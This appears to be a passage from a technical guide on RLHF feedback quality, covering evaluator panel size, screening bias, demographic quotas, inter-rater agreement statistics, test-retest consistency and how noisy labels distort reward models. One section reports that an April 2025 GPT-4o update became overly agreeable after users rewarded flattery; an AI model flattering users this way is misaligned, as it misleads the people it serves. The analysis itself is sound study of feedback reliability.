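One panel in three therefore either includes no one from the minority who dislike jokes or is mostly made up of them. With 50 people, the chance of a majority against jokes falls to about 0.1%, and the chance of including no one from the minority is about 1 in 56 million. About 96% of panels that size contain between 9 and 21 people who dislike jokes.

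A screening test can undo much of this. Suppose the researchers like jokes and write a test in which 6 of the 20 comparisons depend on whether the candidate likes them too. Each candidate agrees with the researchers 90% of the time where their tastes match and 10% of the time where they differ. If the pass mark is 15 out of 20, about 99% of the people who like jokes pass, but 15% of the people who dislike them do. People who dislike jokes fall from 30% of the candidates to about 6% of those who pass, so a panel of 50 would contain about three of them.

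The pass mark in this example is the same as OpenAI's soft cutoff for rankings. A test of agreement with researchers cannot distinguish careless candidates from those with different taste, and it shifts the whole panel towards the researchers' own preferences. The test did not clearly make OpenAI's panel more consistent, either. The screened contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, while a separate group hired from the same vendors without a test agreed about 77% of the time. A safer test would use items with a right answer, such as which of two summaries contains a false date, and would repeat items to check whether candidates give the same answer.

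### Error and disagreement

Three evaluators all pick the curt boiler letter over the warm one, but for different reasons. The first clicked the wrong draft, which is a random error. The second had a trainer at the vendor who told everyone to prefer short answers, which is a systematic error shared by the evaluators they trained. The third likes short letters and really disagrees with people who like warm ones.

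A larger panel reduces random error and averages out individual quirks, but it doesn't correct an error that all the evaluators share. Suppose a vendor's training leaves 60% of its evaluators disliking jokes, when only 30% of the public does. A panel of five from that vendor has a majority against jokes 68% of the time, and a panel of 50 has one 90% of the time, so the larger panel is more likely to misrepresent the public. A larger panel doesn't remove real disagreement either, though it gives the company a better estimate of how people divide.

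Evaluators sometimes disagree because the instructions leave a choice open. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf et al., 2025) gives the example of a user who feels tired and has trouble concentrating. An evaluator might want the reply to be accurate, refer the user to an expert and avoid causing anxiety. Someone who ranks these reasonable aims differently will choose a different reply, and the label does not record the ranking. Buyl and colleagues call this room for judgment "discretion" and report that evaluators in two public safety datasets frequently used it arbitrarily. A company that asks for a one-line reason with some of the labels can at least see which aim an evaluator put first.

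Training only on items that all raters agree on, to avoid the problem of choosing a panel, apparently discards much of what there is to learn. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach with ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five responses to gender-related prompts for toxicity and four other qualities. About three people rated each response, and they disagreed on about 85% of them. Training on all the toxicity ratings reduced the toxicity of the models' outputs by 0.242 on the study's scale, while training only on unanimous items reduced it by 0.039. The unanimous set was also far smaller, which must explain part of the gap. But averaging the ratings for each response, which also leaves one rating per response but keeps the disputed ones, reduced toxicity by 0.229.

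### The mark that instructions leave

Detailed instructions reduce disagreement among evaluators by settling some choices in advance. They can also give all the evaluators the same bias, and hiring more people who read the same instructions does not remove it.

In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) measured how strongly instructions shape what people produce. For 14 benchmarks of language understanding, they compared the questions crowdworkers had written with the examples in the workers' instructions. The most common wording pattern in each benchmark's instructions appeared, on average, in 73% of the examples and about 60% of the workers' questions. In a benchmark meant to test common sense about time, all three examples about the duration of events used the phrase "how long", and so did 88% of the workers' questions about duration, although there are many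 other ways to ask about it.

Parmar and colleagues checked whether workers would have used these patterns anyway because the patterns suit the task. For two of the benchmarks, they compared questions that workers had written with and without examples, and the patterns were much less common without them. More examples did not reliably help, since in several benchmarks with relatively many examples, the pattern was even more common in the workers' questions than in the instructions.

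The models then learned the pattern. When the researchers trained smaller models only on questions that contained it, the average score fell from 55.9 on test questions with the pattern to 42.2 on those without. For larger models, it fell from 54.5 to 50.0. The models date from around 2020, and the larger ones' scores fell less, so the size of the effect today is uncertain. The crowdworkers were also writing questions, whereas evaluators in RLHF mostly choose between finished outputs and have fewer ways to copy an example. But if all the preferred answers in a guide are bulleted lists, evaluators get an obvious hint that they can follow without writing anything.

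The order of priorities in the instructions also matters. OpenAI told its contractors to put helpfulness first when they labelled the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first when they judged the finished models. A contractor who followed both sets of instructions could prefer one answer when labelling and a different one when judging. If that contractor marks the new model down, the change of instructions may be the cause.

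Parmar and colleagues suggest keeping a growing pool of varied examples and showing each worker a different random selection. For preference labels, a company could also give a few evaluators only a sentence or two of instruction and have them judge some items. If their choices differ from the main panel's in a consistent direction, the instructions are a likely reason.

### Demographics and the trained model

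Ali and colleagues also tested whether it matters whose ratings a model learns from. They fine-tuned seven language models separately on equal numbers of ratings from women and men, liberals and conservatives, and White and Black participants. Models trained on women's ratings produced text that was about 3.5 percentage points less toxic than models trained on men's. Training on liberals' ratings produced about 5 points more emotional awareness than training on conservatives', and training on White participants' ratings produced nearly 5 points more than training on Black participants'.

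These results don't show that one group gives better feedback. GPT-4o-mini scored the outputs, and its scores agreed with human experts' in 85% of cases. Black participants rated the same responses as more emotionally aware than White participants did, so the two groups seem to understand emotional awareness differently. A model that faithfully learned the Black participants' standard could still get a low score from a judge that used a different standard.

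The differences are also modest compared with the variation within each group. For toxicity, agreement within the groups ranged from 0.33 to 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. This limits how much demographic quotas can help. If the traits behind the quotas explain 10% of the variance between evaluators, filling the quotas exactly reduces the evaluators' contribution to the standard error by only about 5%, since $\sqrt{0.9} \approx 0.95$.

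Quotas can still correct a badly skewed panel. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, tested them on PRISM, a 2024 dataset that records the demographics of the people who rated its conversations. To represent adults in the United States, they set quotas for ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age, and allowed each share to be off by a tenth. The largest panel that could meet all the quotas had 145 of the 1,394 available evaluators.

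Many panels of 145 met the quotas, so an algorithm chose among them by lottery. It set the odds so that the person least likely to be picked had the best chance the quotas allowed, then did the same for the next least likely, and so on. This method comes from citizens' assemblies, where it stops the organisers from passing over people with unusual combinations of traits.

Sana and colleagues used DPO to train Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on different parts of the data. GPT-5.2 then ranked the models' answers to 3,000 questions against 75 principles that about 1,000 American adults had proposed and voted on in an earlier project. Among the 8-billion-parameter models, the one trained on the quota panel beat the one trained on everybody in 62% of comparisons. It also won 58% of comparisons with a model trained on the 230 people marked in PRISM as a representative American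 sample.

This looks like strong support for quotas, but another result in the same study makes it doubtful. The researchers also trained a model on all 1,394 people, with each person's labels weighted by that person's chance of selection. Let $L_i$ be the average loss on person $i$'s labels, $q_i$ that person's chance of selection and $k$ the panel size. Averaged over every panel $S$ that the lottery might draw, the quota panel's loss is

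$$\mathbb{E}_S\Big[\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i \in S} L_i\Big] = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i q_i L_i,$$

which is exactly the loss for the weighted model. If better representation were the reason for the quota panel's success, weighting should have helped about as much, and with ten times as many labels behind it. The weighted model beat the unweighted one in only 52% of comparisons.

Something else may therefore explain much of the 62%. Every model received the same number of training updates, so the quota panel's 5,737 comparisons went through training about 20 times, while the full set of 57,750 went through twice. Sana and colleagues retrained the models for the quota panel and the American sample with fewer updates and got the same order with slightly smaller gaps, so the extra training does not explain the whole result. However, they drew only one quota panel, which may have been lucky, and their main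 comparison has no model trained on 145 people picked at random. Only 56 of the panel's 145 members belonged to PRISM's United States sample, because country was not among the seven traits the quotas covered.

Neither study varied the evaluators' expertise, which could matter more than their age or religion when the outputs are medical advice or computer code.

### One reward for two groups

A company with the right people on its panel may still have trouble using their labels. Suppose half the public likes curt letters and half likes warm ones, and a third, hybrid style has a friendly opening and a blunt middle. People give their favourite style a reward of 2, the opposite style −2 and the hybrid 0.5. By the Bradley-Terry formula, each group would pick its favourite over the hybrid 82% of the time.

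When the company pools the labels, the hybrid beats the curt letter in 55% of comparisons, because people who like curt letters choose the hybrid 18% of the time and everyone else chooses it 92% of the time. The hybrid beats the warm letter by the same margin. A single reward model that fits these labels rewards the hybrid about 0.21 more than either of the other letters. If the starting model wrote all three styles equally often, training with $\beta = 0.1$ produces a policy that writes the hybrid 81% of the time. Almost everyone gets a letter other than their favourite.

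The hybrid may be a fair compromise for a company that must offer everybody one style, but the company can't tell from the pooled labels that it is making a compromise. The same 55% would appear if every member of the public slightly preferred the hybrid, and then there would be no conflict. The company can see the two groups only if it keeps each person's labels together.

When the groups differ in size and there is no hybrid, the average can hide the minority's preference. Suppose 60% of people choose the curt letter 88% of the time and the other 40% choose it 12% of the time. The pooled rate is 58%, so the reward model learns only a mild preference for curt letters, but training with the same $\beta$ produces a policy that writes them 96% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues note that the average preference may be the wrong target when a text mainly affects a minority group, and that the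 company may want to give that group's labels more weight. Other methods represent the groups separately during training.

This conflict could make a larger panel worse for a single reward model, and *PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an example. Evaluators compared pairs of short movements by simulated robots that were learning to run, walk or hop. The researchers kept the number of comparisons fixed and drew the labels from 10, 25, 50 or 100 people. They trained several reward models on each set of labels, used those models to train the robots, and used the simulator's own score to measure how well the robots moved.

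All three methods with a single reward model got worse as the pool of evaluators grew. The best of them, a transformer called PrefMMT, fell most sharply. The researchers' own method, PrefMoE, combines four reward models using weights that depend on the movement, and its score barely changed. The two methods were almost level with 10 evaluators, but with 100 evaluators PrefMoE scored 84.3 and PrefMMT scored 77.4, so PrefMMT lost about seven points with the larger pool. It lost about as much in another test, when the researchers flipped a further tenth of the labels at random.

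The experiment shows that adding people without adding labels can make the results worse when the method assumes that everyone wants the same thing. It is not evidence that companies should hire ten people instead of a hundred. The simulator's score has a right answer, and no people judged the trained robots, so the experiment could not detect a model that had learned the tastes of its ten evaluators. It also does not clearly show that PrefMoE handles disagreement between people. PrefMoE's weights depend on the movement and not on the evaluator, so it makes the same prediction for two people who disagree about the same pair. It can learn that people judge a stumble differently from a steady run, which may be what helped.

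### Users or expert testers

Users seem the natural choice for a consumer product, since they are the target population and number in the millions. ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two replies and asks which is better, and *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presumes that OpenAI will train future reward models on these choices.

In live comparisons, a large sample of users preferred the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which turned out to be overly agreeable. A small group of expert testers had noticed a problem and thought the model felt off.

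The likely reason is that the company asked for a quick reaction to a single answer, and most people enjoy being agreed with once. Suppose agreeing with the user adds 0.5 to the immediate reward. An agreeable answer then beats an equally good answer that doesn't agree in 62% of comparisons. A million independent comparisons would measure that 62% to within about a tenth of a percentage point, but they would not show that the same users would object after a week of flattery or after acting on bad advice. The people who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down may also differ from those who don't.

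The case is weaker as an argument for trusting experts. It became famous because the testers turned out to be right, and it doesn't show how often testers feel uneasy about updates that prove harmless. A few testers are also a very small panel with tastes of their own, like the five newspaper editors. To know how much weight to give testers' objections, a company would have to record them before each release and later check which ones were right.

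Experts and users are often better at answering different questions. A doctor can tell whether a list of possible causes of tiredness is accurate, and a patient can tell whether it was frightening to read. If the company asks both only for an overall preference, it mixes those judgments. It would do better to ask experts about particular faults, such as false claims or agreement with a mistaken user, and to ask users, including some who have used the new version for a week or two, what they find clear and useful. When experts object to something users like, the company should find out why before it releases the update, even if the users far outnumber the experts.

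## How to measure the reliability of feedback

A company can judge how far to trust a panel's labels by checking whether different evaluators make the same choice on an item, and whether one evaluator makes the same choice when shown the item again. A panel can do well on both checks and still mislead the company, because neither measures whether the target population would make the same choices.

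### Agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two evaluators choose the same draft. An agreement rate of 80% means little unless we know how often the evaluators would agree by chance. Two evaluators choosing at random would agree, on average, on half of two-way choices and a quarter of four-way choices.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

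Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement one would expect if each evaluator kept their overall rate of picking $A$ but ignored what was in the drafts. Kappa is 0 at chance and 1 when agreement is perfect. The same raw agreement can give quite different values, as two evaluators judging 100 items show:

| Each evaluator picks A | Both pick A | Both pick B | They differ | Agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
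|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 40 | 40 | 20 | 80% | 50% | 0.60 |
| 80% of the time | 70 | 10 | 20 | 80% | 68% | 0.38 |

In the second row, chance agreement is $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68$, which leaves little room for agreement above chance. The lower kappa also reflects a real difference in how often the evaluators agree on $B$. When the first evaluator picks $B$, the second agrees in only 10 of 20 cases, compared with 40 of 50 in the balanced case.

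For preference labels, though, kappa depends on what $A$ stands for. Suppose $A$ is the new version of the writing assistant, and each evaluator prefers it 80% of the time. Kappa is then 0.38. If the company instead shows the drafts in random order and records "left" or "right", each evaluator picks left about half the time, and the same choices give a kappa of 0.60. The first value measures how well the evaluators agree on which letters the new version made worse. The second measures how much more often they pick the same draft than they would by choosing at random, which is closer to what matters for a reward model. A company that compares its kappa with a published one should check how the other study coded the choices.

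Chance agreement also matters when comparing studies that offer different numbers of options. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues agreed with one another on about 60% of four-way choices, while InstructGPT's screened contractors agreed on 72.6% of two-way comparisons. If all options are equally popular, these rates give nearly equal kappas of 0.47 and 0.45. The 2019 researchers and Scale's evaluators agreed 46% of the time on summaries, for a kappa of about 0.28, and 38% of the time on whether a text was positive, for a kappa of about 0.17.

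Ziegler and colleagues found that people often disagreed even when they understood the task in the same way and tried to be consistent, especially when two outputs were similar. Similar pairs are common in RLHF because the same policy usually generates both outputs. If agreement falls from one round to the next, it may therefore be only because the outputs have become more similar.

Krippendorff's alpha handles panels of any size, evaluators who skipped some items, and scores as well as choices. It is

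$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e},$$

where $D_o$ is the average disagreement between two labels on the same item and $D_e$ is the average between two labels drawn from the whole dataset. The analyst chooses how to count disagreement. Ku, Li and colleagues (2023), in *ImagenHub*, had three people score each image generator's pictures as 0, 0.5 or 1. They reported alpha alongside Fleiss' kappa, a relative of Cohen's for larger panels, which counts 0 against 0.5 as just as bad as 0 against 1. Alpha can treat the smaller gap as a smaller disagreement, so they expected it to come out higher. Two studies that report "agreement" on the same scores can differ for this reason alone.

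### Two panels of three

All of these statistics are unstable when there are very few evaluators. Chang, Mao and Qi (*PADMÉ*, 2026) showed six colleagues at their software company pairs of conversations between a customer-service agent and a simulated customer. For each pair, the evaluators picked the better conversation on one criterion, such as friendliness. Three people judged 75 pairs, and the other three judged a different 75.

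The first panel was unanimous on 44 pairs and split two to one on 31. In every split, two of the three pairings of evaluators disagree, so the average disagreement is $\tfrac{31}{75} \times \tfrac{2}{3} \approx 0.28$. Chance disagreement is about 0.5, so alpha is $1 - 0.28/0.5 \approx 0.45$. The second panel was unanimous on only 33 pairs, and its alpha was 0.24.

The second panel's lower figure doesn't show that it was less reliable. Its conversations may have been harder to judge, and nobody judged both sets. The 95% intervals also overlap (0.29 to 0.60 for the first panel, 0.09 to 0.38 for the second). They are about as wide as chance differences in which 75 pairs each panel received would make them, so they don't account for chance differences in who was on each panel.

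Comparing pairs of members within a panel gives some idea of the second kind of luck, because all members of a panel judged the same conversations. In the first panel, kappa was 0.63, 0.41 or 0.32, depending on the pair. In the second, it was 0.34, 0.27 or 0.12. A company that had hired only two of the first panel's three members could have reported anything from fairly good to rather poor agreement.

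Chang and colleagues also asked the evaluators how sure they were. Alpha was 0.55 on the 41 pairs where all three felt certain and 0.27 on the rest. A confidence rating takes a second click and shows whether a low overall alpha comes mainly from close calls.

### Scores and averages

When evaluators give scores, the usual measure is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between the items themselves. In terms of the variance components used earlier for sizing a panel, it is

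$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{item}} + \sigma^2_{\text{evaluator}} + \sigma^2_{\text{residual}}}.$$

The $\rho$ in the design effect is the evaluators' share of this total. A company wants that share to be small and the items' share to be large.

This measure has several versions, which can give very different results. If one evaluator scores three letters 60, 70 and 80 and another scores them 40, 50 and 60, the formula gives 0.33, because the second evaluator is 20 points harsher. A version that leaves out the evaluator term gives 1, because both evaluators put the letters in the same order with the same gaps. That version is enough for a company that only wants to know which letter is best, unless different people score different letters, since a letter's score then depends on who read it.

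The intraclass correlation also depends on how much the items vary. If the letters' quality has a standard deviation of 20 points and the scoring error has a standard deviation of 15, the correlation is $400/625 = 0.64$. If the company keeps only its better letters and the standard deviation of their quality falls to 10, the correlation falls to 0.31, even though the evaluators are as careful as before.

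Averaging several evaluators' scores for each item makes the result more reliable. If one evaluator's scores have reliability $R$, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of an average over $k$ evaluators:

$$R_k = \frac{kR}{1 + (k-1)R}.$$

Averaging ratings from $k$ evaluators whose errors are independent divides the error variance by $k$ and leaves the variance between items unchanged. If one evaluator's ratings have a reliability of 0.40, the average has a reliability of about 0.67 with three evaluators and 0.77 with five. Reaching 0.80 takes six.

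The formula assumes that the evaluators' errors are independent, and a shared error breaks this assumption without leaving any trace in the agreement figures. Suppose that 30% of the variance in each newspaper editor's scores reflects quality as the public sees it, 10% reflects a house style that all the editors share, and 60% is each editor's own error. The editors agree because of the first two parts, so their measured reliability is 0.40. For an average of five editors, the formula gives 0.77, but the share that reflects the public's view is only

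$$\frac{0.30}{0.30 + 0.10 + 0.60/5} \approx 0.58.$$

It can never exceed 0.75, however many editors the company hires.

Agreement can rise while the labels get worse. Suppose the editors attend a training session that strengthens their shared taste for short letters, so that house style accounts for 30% of the variance in their ratings and each editor's own errors for 40%. Measured reliability rises from 0.40 to 0.60, but the public's view accounts for only 44% of the variance in the five-editor average, down from 58%.

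Teams often treat higher agreement as the goal. Ku and colleagues revised their rating guidelines several times to raise it, and ended up with a checklist that evaluators could apply easily. Such revisions can raise alpha either by clarifying a vague question or by giving every evaluator the same shortcut.

### The limit on predicting one person's choice

Disagreement among evaluators limits how well any reward model can predict a single label. Let $q$ be the share of evaluators who would pick the more popular draft of an item. Two evaluators chosen at random both pick it with probability $q^2$ and both pick the other with probability $(1-q)^2$, so they agree with probability

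$$a = q^2 + (1-q)^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[1 + (2q-1)^2\big].$$

A model that doesn't know whose label it is predicting can do no better than always choose the popular draft, which is right with probability $q$. If $q$ is the same for every item, solving for it gives

$$q = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 + \sqrt{2a - 1}\big).$$

For InstructGPT's 72.6% agreement, this is $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 + \sqrt{0.452}) \approx 0.84$. Even a perfect reward model would be wrong about one label in six.

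In practice $q$ varies between items, which lowers the limit because the average of $(2q-1)^2$ is then larger than the square of the average. At the other extreme, if everyone agreed on 45.2% of the items and split evenly on the rest, evaluators would still agree 72.6% of the time, but the best possible accuracy would also fall to 72.6%. The true limit is between 73% and 84%, and raw agreement isn't enough to narrow it further. Collecting several labels for each item in a subset would help, by showing how many items are close calls.

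A model's accuracy can exceed the rate at which evaluators agree with each other. When two evaluators disagree, at least one of them has departed from the popular choice, whereas a good model makes the popular choice every time. An accuracy of 75% therefore doesn't mean the model has beaten the humans, though people sometimes read it that way because they treat the agreement figure as the limit. An accuracy of 90% on the same labels would be suspicious. The likely causes are training items that leaked into the test or clues to who gave each label, although chance could also produce it in a very small test.

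OpenAI's unscreened contractors agreed with each other 77% of the time, which limits the accuracy of predicting their labels to about 87%. A similar calculation gives a limit of about 76% for the four-way choices on which Ziegler and colleagues agreed 60% of the time. These limits apply only to predicting labels from the same kind of evaluator. For example, a reward model could reach the limit for the newspaper editors by learning their house style perfectly.

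### Asking the same person twice

Test-retest consistency is the share of repeated items on which an evaluator makes the same choice again. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) measured it on a task that people had strong personal reasons to care about. In the study, 87 people supplied some of their past ChatGPT queries and facts about themselves. For each query, a language model wrote one answer that could use those facts and one that could not, and the person chose between them.

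Ten of the participants returned three days later and judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 51 times (68.0%). When they had first called an answer "much" better, they preferred it again in 34 of 46 cases (73.9%), and when they had called it "slightly" better, in 17 of 29 (58.6%). Random choices would match 50% of the time or less, since the scale also allowed a tie.

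These estimates come from only 75 repeats by ten people. Even if the repeats were independent, the 95% interval around 68% would be about 11 points either way. The 15-point difference between strong and slight preferences has an interval of about 22 points either way, so it could be due to chance. It is still plausible, and the researchers relied on it when they decided to test their models only on strong preferences. Their best model predicted 72.8% of those for people it had not trained on, which is almost the same as the 73.9% rate at which participants repeated their own strong choices. By the formula above, however, that repeat rate would allow a model that knew each person's taste to reach about 85%.

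Repeats are most useful in combination with agreement between people. For two-way choices shown in random order, $2a - 1$ is the correlation between two labels. Suppose evaluators repeat their own choices 85% of the time and agree with one another 73% of the time. The correlations are 0.70 and 0.46, and they divide the variance of a label into three parts:

- 46% is common to the panel, including any error its members share;
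- 24% is stable but personal, because an evaluator repeats it and the others do not follow;
- 30% changes from one occasion to the next.

The earlier variance formula combined the second and third parts in the residual, but they call for different remedies. Labels from more people average out both, but the company may want to study the personal part first because it can contain real differences in taste. If most of the disagreement comes from the third part, clearer items or shorter shifts may help, and modeling each person's preferences adds little.

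The gap between the two occasions needs some care. After ten minutes, an evaluator may remember the first answer, which makes consistency look better than it is. After six months, the evaluator's taste may have changed for good reasons.

### Evaluators without settled preferences

An evaluator who changes an answer may have been careless, or may never have had a preference to record. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that the second explanation is often right, drawing on decades of survey research. In a 1964 study, the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave nearly unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart.

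They also looked for inconsistent scores in two datasets that use a scale from 0 to 100. In PRISM, people scored chatbot responses, and in *PluriHarms* (2026), 100 people in the United States scored how harmful prompts were. The researchers used a text-similarity model to find nearly identical prompts that the same person had scored. They called two scores inconsistent if they were at least 15 points apart, roughly one standard deviation of the shifts in a person's scores.

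| Dataset | Similar pairs | Inconsistent | Median evaluator's own rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 683 | 136 (19.9%) | 56.4% |
| *PluriHarms* | 673 | 240 (35.7%) | 36.7% |

The PRISM figures are hard to reconcile. A robustness check in the same paper uses the same similarity threshold but finds 43,933 pairs, 54.9% of them inconsistent.

Both overall rates in the table include some differences that don't indicate unreliable feedback. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM had the same prompt and the same response. In most of the others, the evaluator was scoring a different answer to the same question. The harm scores came from seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers judged that four of those pairs differed in ways that should affect the score. By their classification, evaluators correctly gave the worse prompt a clearly higher score in about 106 of the 673 comparisons, but these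 are still counted in the 35.7%.

The cleanest evidence is a set of 44 cases in PRISM where one person scored the same response, from the same model to the same prompt, at least 15 points apart. The average gap was 35 points. The researchers sorted the cases by what they thought had gone wrong:

| Explanation | Cases | Example, with one person's scores |
|---|---|---|
| No preference to measure | 25 | A polite greeting in reply to "Hello": 10, 50, 100 |
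| Preference made up on the spot | 14 | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87, 54 |
| Mistake in doing the task | 4 | A response that only repeated the user's words: 47, 1 |
| Real but unsettled view | 1 | Agreement that no one who leads an insurrection can be a good person: 63, 85 |

The scores show that some people's judgments changed a lot. The explanations are less certain, because the researchers inferred them largely from the content. They assigned all 18 greetings and similar exchanges to the first group because they reasoned that nobody could have a real preference about a greeting. They also acknowledge that they can't estimate how common each kind is overall, because they selected only inconsistent cases.

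One study tested the effect of wording with three pairs of prompts that its researchers considered equivalent. In 16.7% of cases, an evaluator's scores for the two versions differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. But the average score for the reworded version was 15 points lower, so people may have read it as a milder request. If so, they were responding to a difference in meaning, which would not show that their preferences were unstable.

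#### Filtering out the inconsistent evaluators

The paper claims that removing the most inconsistent evaluators flips the majority verdict, harmful or not, for 18.6% of prompts. Its simulations repeatedly drew five evaluators for each prompt and counted a score above 50 as a vote for "harmful". An appendix reports that 17 prompts flipped when only the more consistent half of the evaluators voted, and 11 when only the less consistent half did. It is unclear how the 18.6% follows from these counts. Removing half the evaluators at random would also flip some close verdicts, so a fair test would subtract those flips.

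Repeated items did not decide who counted as consistent here. The researchers grouped the prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and computed

$$\text{inconsistency ratio} = \frac{\text{variance of a person's scores within a theme}}{\text{expected variance in random groups of that person's scores}}.$$

An evaluator who scores every privacy prompt at 90 gets a low ratio and looks consistent, while one who distinguishes harmless privacy questions from serious ones gets a higher ratio. On average, evaluators gave 6 points to a question about where the head of Goldman Sachs went to college and 51 to a question about personal details in pupils' school records. Both could reasonably be classed as privacy questions, and scoring them so differently shows good judgment.

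Evaluators with low ratios also gave harm scores that were 13.2 points higher on average, and the correlation between the ratio and a person's mean score was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency biases the data towards leniency. The scale's upper limit could produce the same pattern. For example, a lenient evaluator might score five prompts from a harmful theme 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100, and five milder prompts from elsewhere 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40. A stricter evaluator would add 30 points to every score, but the scale stops at 100, so the harmful prompts get one 90 and four 100s.

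The lenient evaluator's ratio is 0.20 and the strict one's is 0.03, so the strict evaluator looks nearly eight times as consistent, although both are perfectly consistent. Dividing by each person's overall variance was meant to correct for differences in how people use the scale, but it doesn't remove this effect, because the scale's upper limit compresses ratings of the harmful theme much more than ratings of the milder prompts. The lower limit similarly compresses ratings of mild themes, so the overall effect depends on the mix of prompts.

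This example shows that the explanation is possible, but it may not account for the whole correlation. Researchers could test it by recomputing the ratio only for prompts that most people score near the middle, or by checking whether people with low ratios also change their answers less on true repeats. Until someone does that, filtering by this ratio may mostly remove lenient people from the panel. Giving evaluators less weight because of such a ratio would have the same problem.

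Ghafouri and colleagues say they have not shown that filtering or weighting by their measures produces a better reward model. They also found that age, politics, education and other traits barely predicted who was inconsistent. In their statistical model, the theme accounted for about half of the remaining variation in the ratio and the person for only about a tenth. If the ratio measures anything useful, it points to difficult topics more than to bad evaluators.

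### A minimal protocol

A company can learn most of what it needs to know about how reliable its feedback is from a few checks planned before it collects any labels. Each check takes few resources compared with a round of training on misleading data.

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each evaluator's items, with at least 20 other items in between and preferably in a different session. If five people each judge 2,000 items at 50 cents a label, repeating 5% adds 500 labels and \$250 to a cost of \$5,000. They suggest at least 15 to 20 repeats per person, which is enough to identify someone who clicks at random but too few to rank the other evaluators by consistency. Someone who tends to repeat their earlier answer 80% of the time will usually do so on anywhere from 60% to 95% of 20 repeats. With 100 repeats, the range narrows to about 72–88%.

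**Swapping the order of the drafts on half of the repeats** shows whether position affects evaluators' choices. An evaluator who always clicks the left-hand draft looks perfectly consistent until the drafts are swapped, when every choice reverses. If the panel repeats 85% of its choices in the original order but only 70% with the drafts swapped, position is affecting many of them. Randomising the order in the main data keeps this from favouring either version of the assistant, but the labels still carry less information than they seem to.

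Some items need labels from several people, and the groups should change from item to item. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how alike language models' answers are, used eight evaluators and assigned three of them to each of 90 pairs of responses, so each person judged 33 or 34 pairs. If the groups rotate evenly, any two people share about ten items, so an analyst can compare everyone on the panel.

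Chang and colleagues collected 450 labels on 150 pairs of conversations from two fixed panels of three people. If they had rotated all six people through every possible group of three, each person would still have judged 75 pairs, and any two people would have shared about 30. The researchers could then have seen whether the low agreement came from particular people or from difficult conversations, without collecting more labels. A company that can't afford three labels on every item can have several people label a small part of the data. Ziegler and colleagues, for example, sent 5% of their items to five different evaluators.

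**Confidence intervals should account for variation between evaluators.** Suppose five people each rate 100 items twice, and their consistency rates are 90%, 85%, 80%, 70% and 60%. The average is 77%. Treating the 500 repeats as independent gives a confidence interval of about 4 points either way. But the five rates have a standard deviation of 12 points, and an interval that accounts for this variation is about 15 points either way.

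On larger panels, the analyst can estimate the uncertainty in an agreement statistic by resampling whole evaluators, with all their labels, and recomputing the statistic each time. With three to five people, resampling is unreliable, so it is better to publish each evaluator's consistency and each pair's agreement, along with the number of items each figure is based on.

These checks will not reveal an evaluator who always takes "helpful" to mean "comforting" when the company meant "informative", because that person's answers may be perfectly consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing 10 to 20 evaluators about how they read the criteria. A company with a small panel can interview everyone.

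## What unreliable labels do to the trained system

Random errors in the labels weaken the preferences that a reward model learns, but collecting more labels repairs most of the damage. This does not work for systematic errors, because they change which preferences the model learns, and more labels with the same errors only make it learn those preferences more exactly.

### Labels flipped at random

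Suppose an evaluator prefers the warm boiler letter to the curt one with probability $p$, but clicks the wrong draft in a share $e$ of cases. The warm letter gets the label if the evaluator prefers it and clicks correctly, or prefers the curt one and misclicks:

$$p' = p(1-e) + (1-p)e = (1-2e)\,p + e.$$

With $p = 0.80$ and $e = 0.25$, the warm letter gets only 65% of the labels. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward gap falls from $\log(0.80/0.20) \approx 1.39$ to $\log(0.65/0.35) \approx 0.62$, less than half its true size.

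The order of the two drafts survives, because the same formula gives

$$p' - \tfrac12 = (1-2e)\big(p - \tfrac12\big).$$

The warm letter keeps its majority as long as fewer than half the labels flip. But when a quarter of them flip, its lead over an even split falls from 30 points to 15. The number of labels needed to detect a lead grows roughly with $1/(1-2e)^2$, where $e$ is the fraction of labels that flip, so here it roughly quadruples. A standard test at the 5% level, with an 80% chance of finding the preference, needs about 19 labels if 80% of labels favor the warm letter and about 85 if 65% do.

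Flips also shrink strong preferences more than weak ones. With a quarter of labels flipped:

| True preference | Recorded preference | True reward gap | Learned reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 55% | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| 80% | 65% | 1.39 | 0.62 |
| 95% | 72.5% | 2.94 | 0.97 |
| 99% | 74.5% | 4.60 | 1.07 |

If a quarter of labels are flipped at random, the learned reward gap cannot exceed $\log 3 \approx 1.10$, even when all evaluators agree. Suppose evaluators reject a letter containing an invented legal threat 99% of the time and prefer short paragraphs 60% of the time. The first gap should be about 11 times the second, but the reward model learns a ratio of about 5. Random error therefore gives mild shared tastes more weight relative to serious faults.

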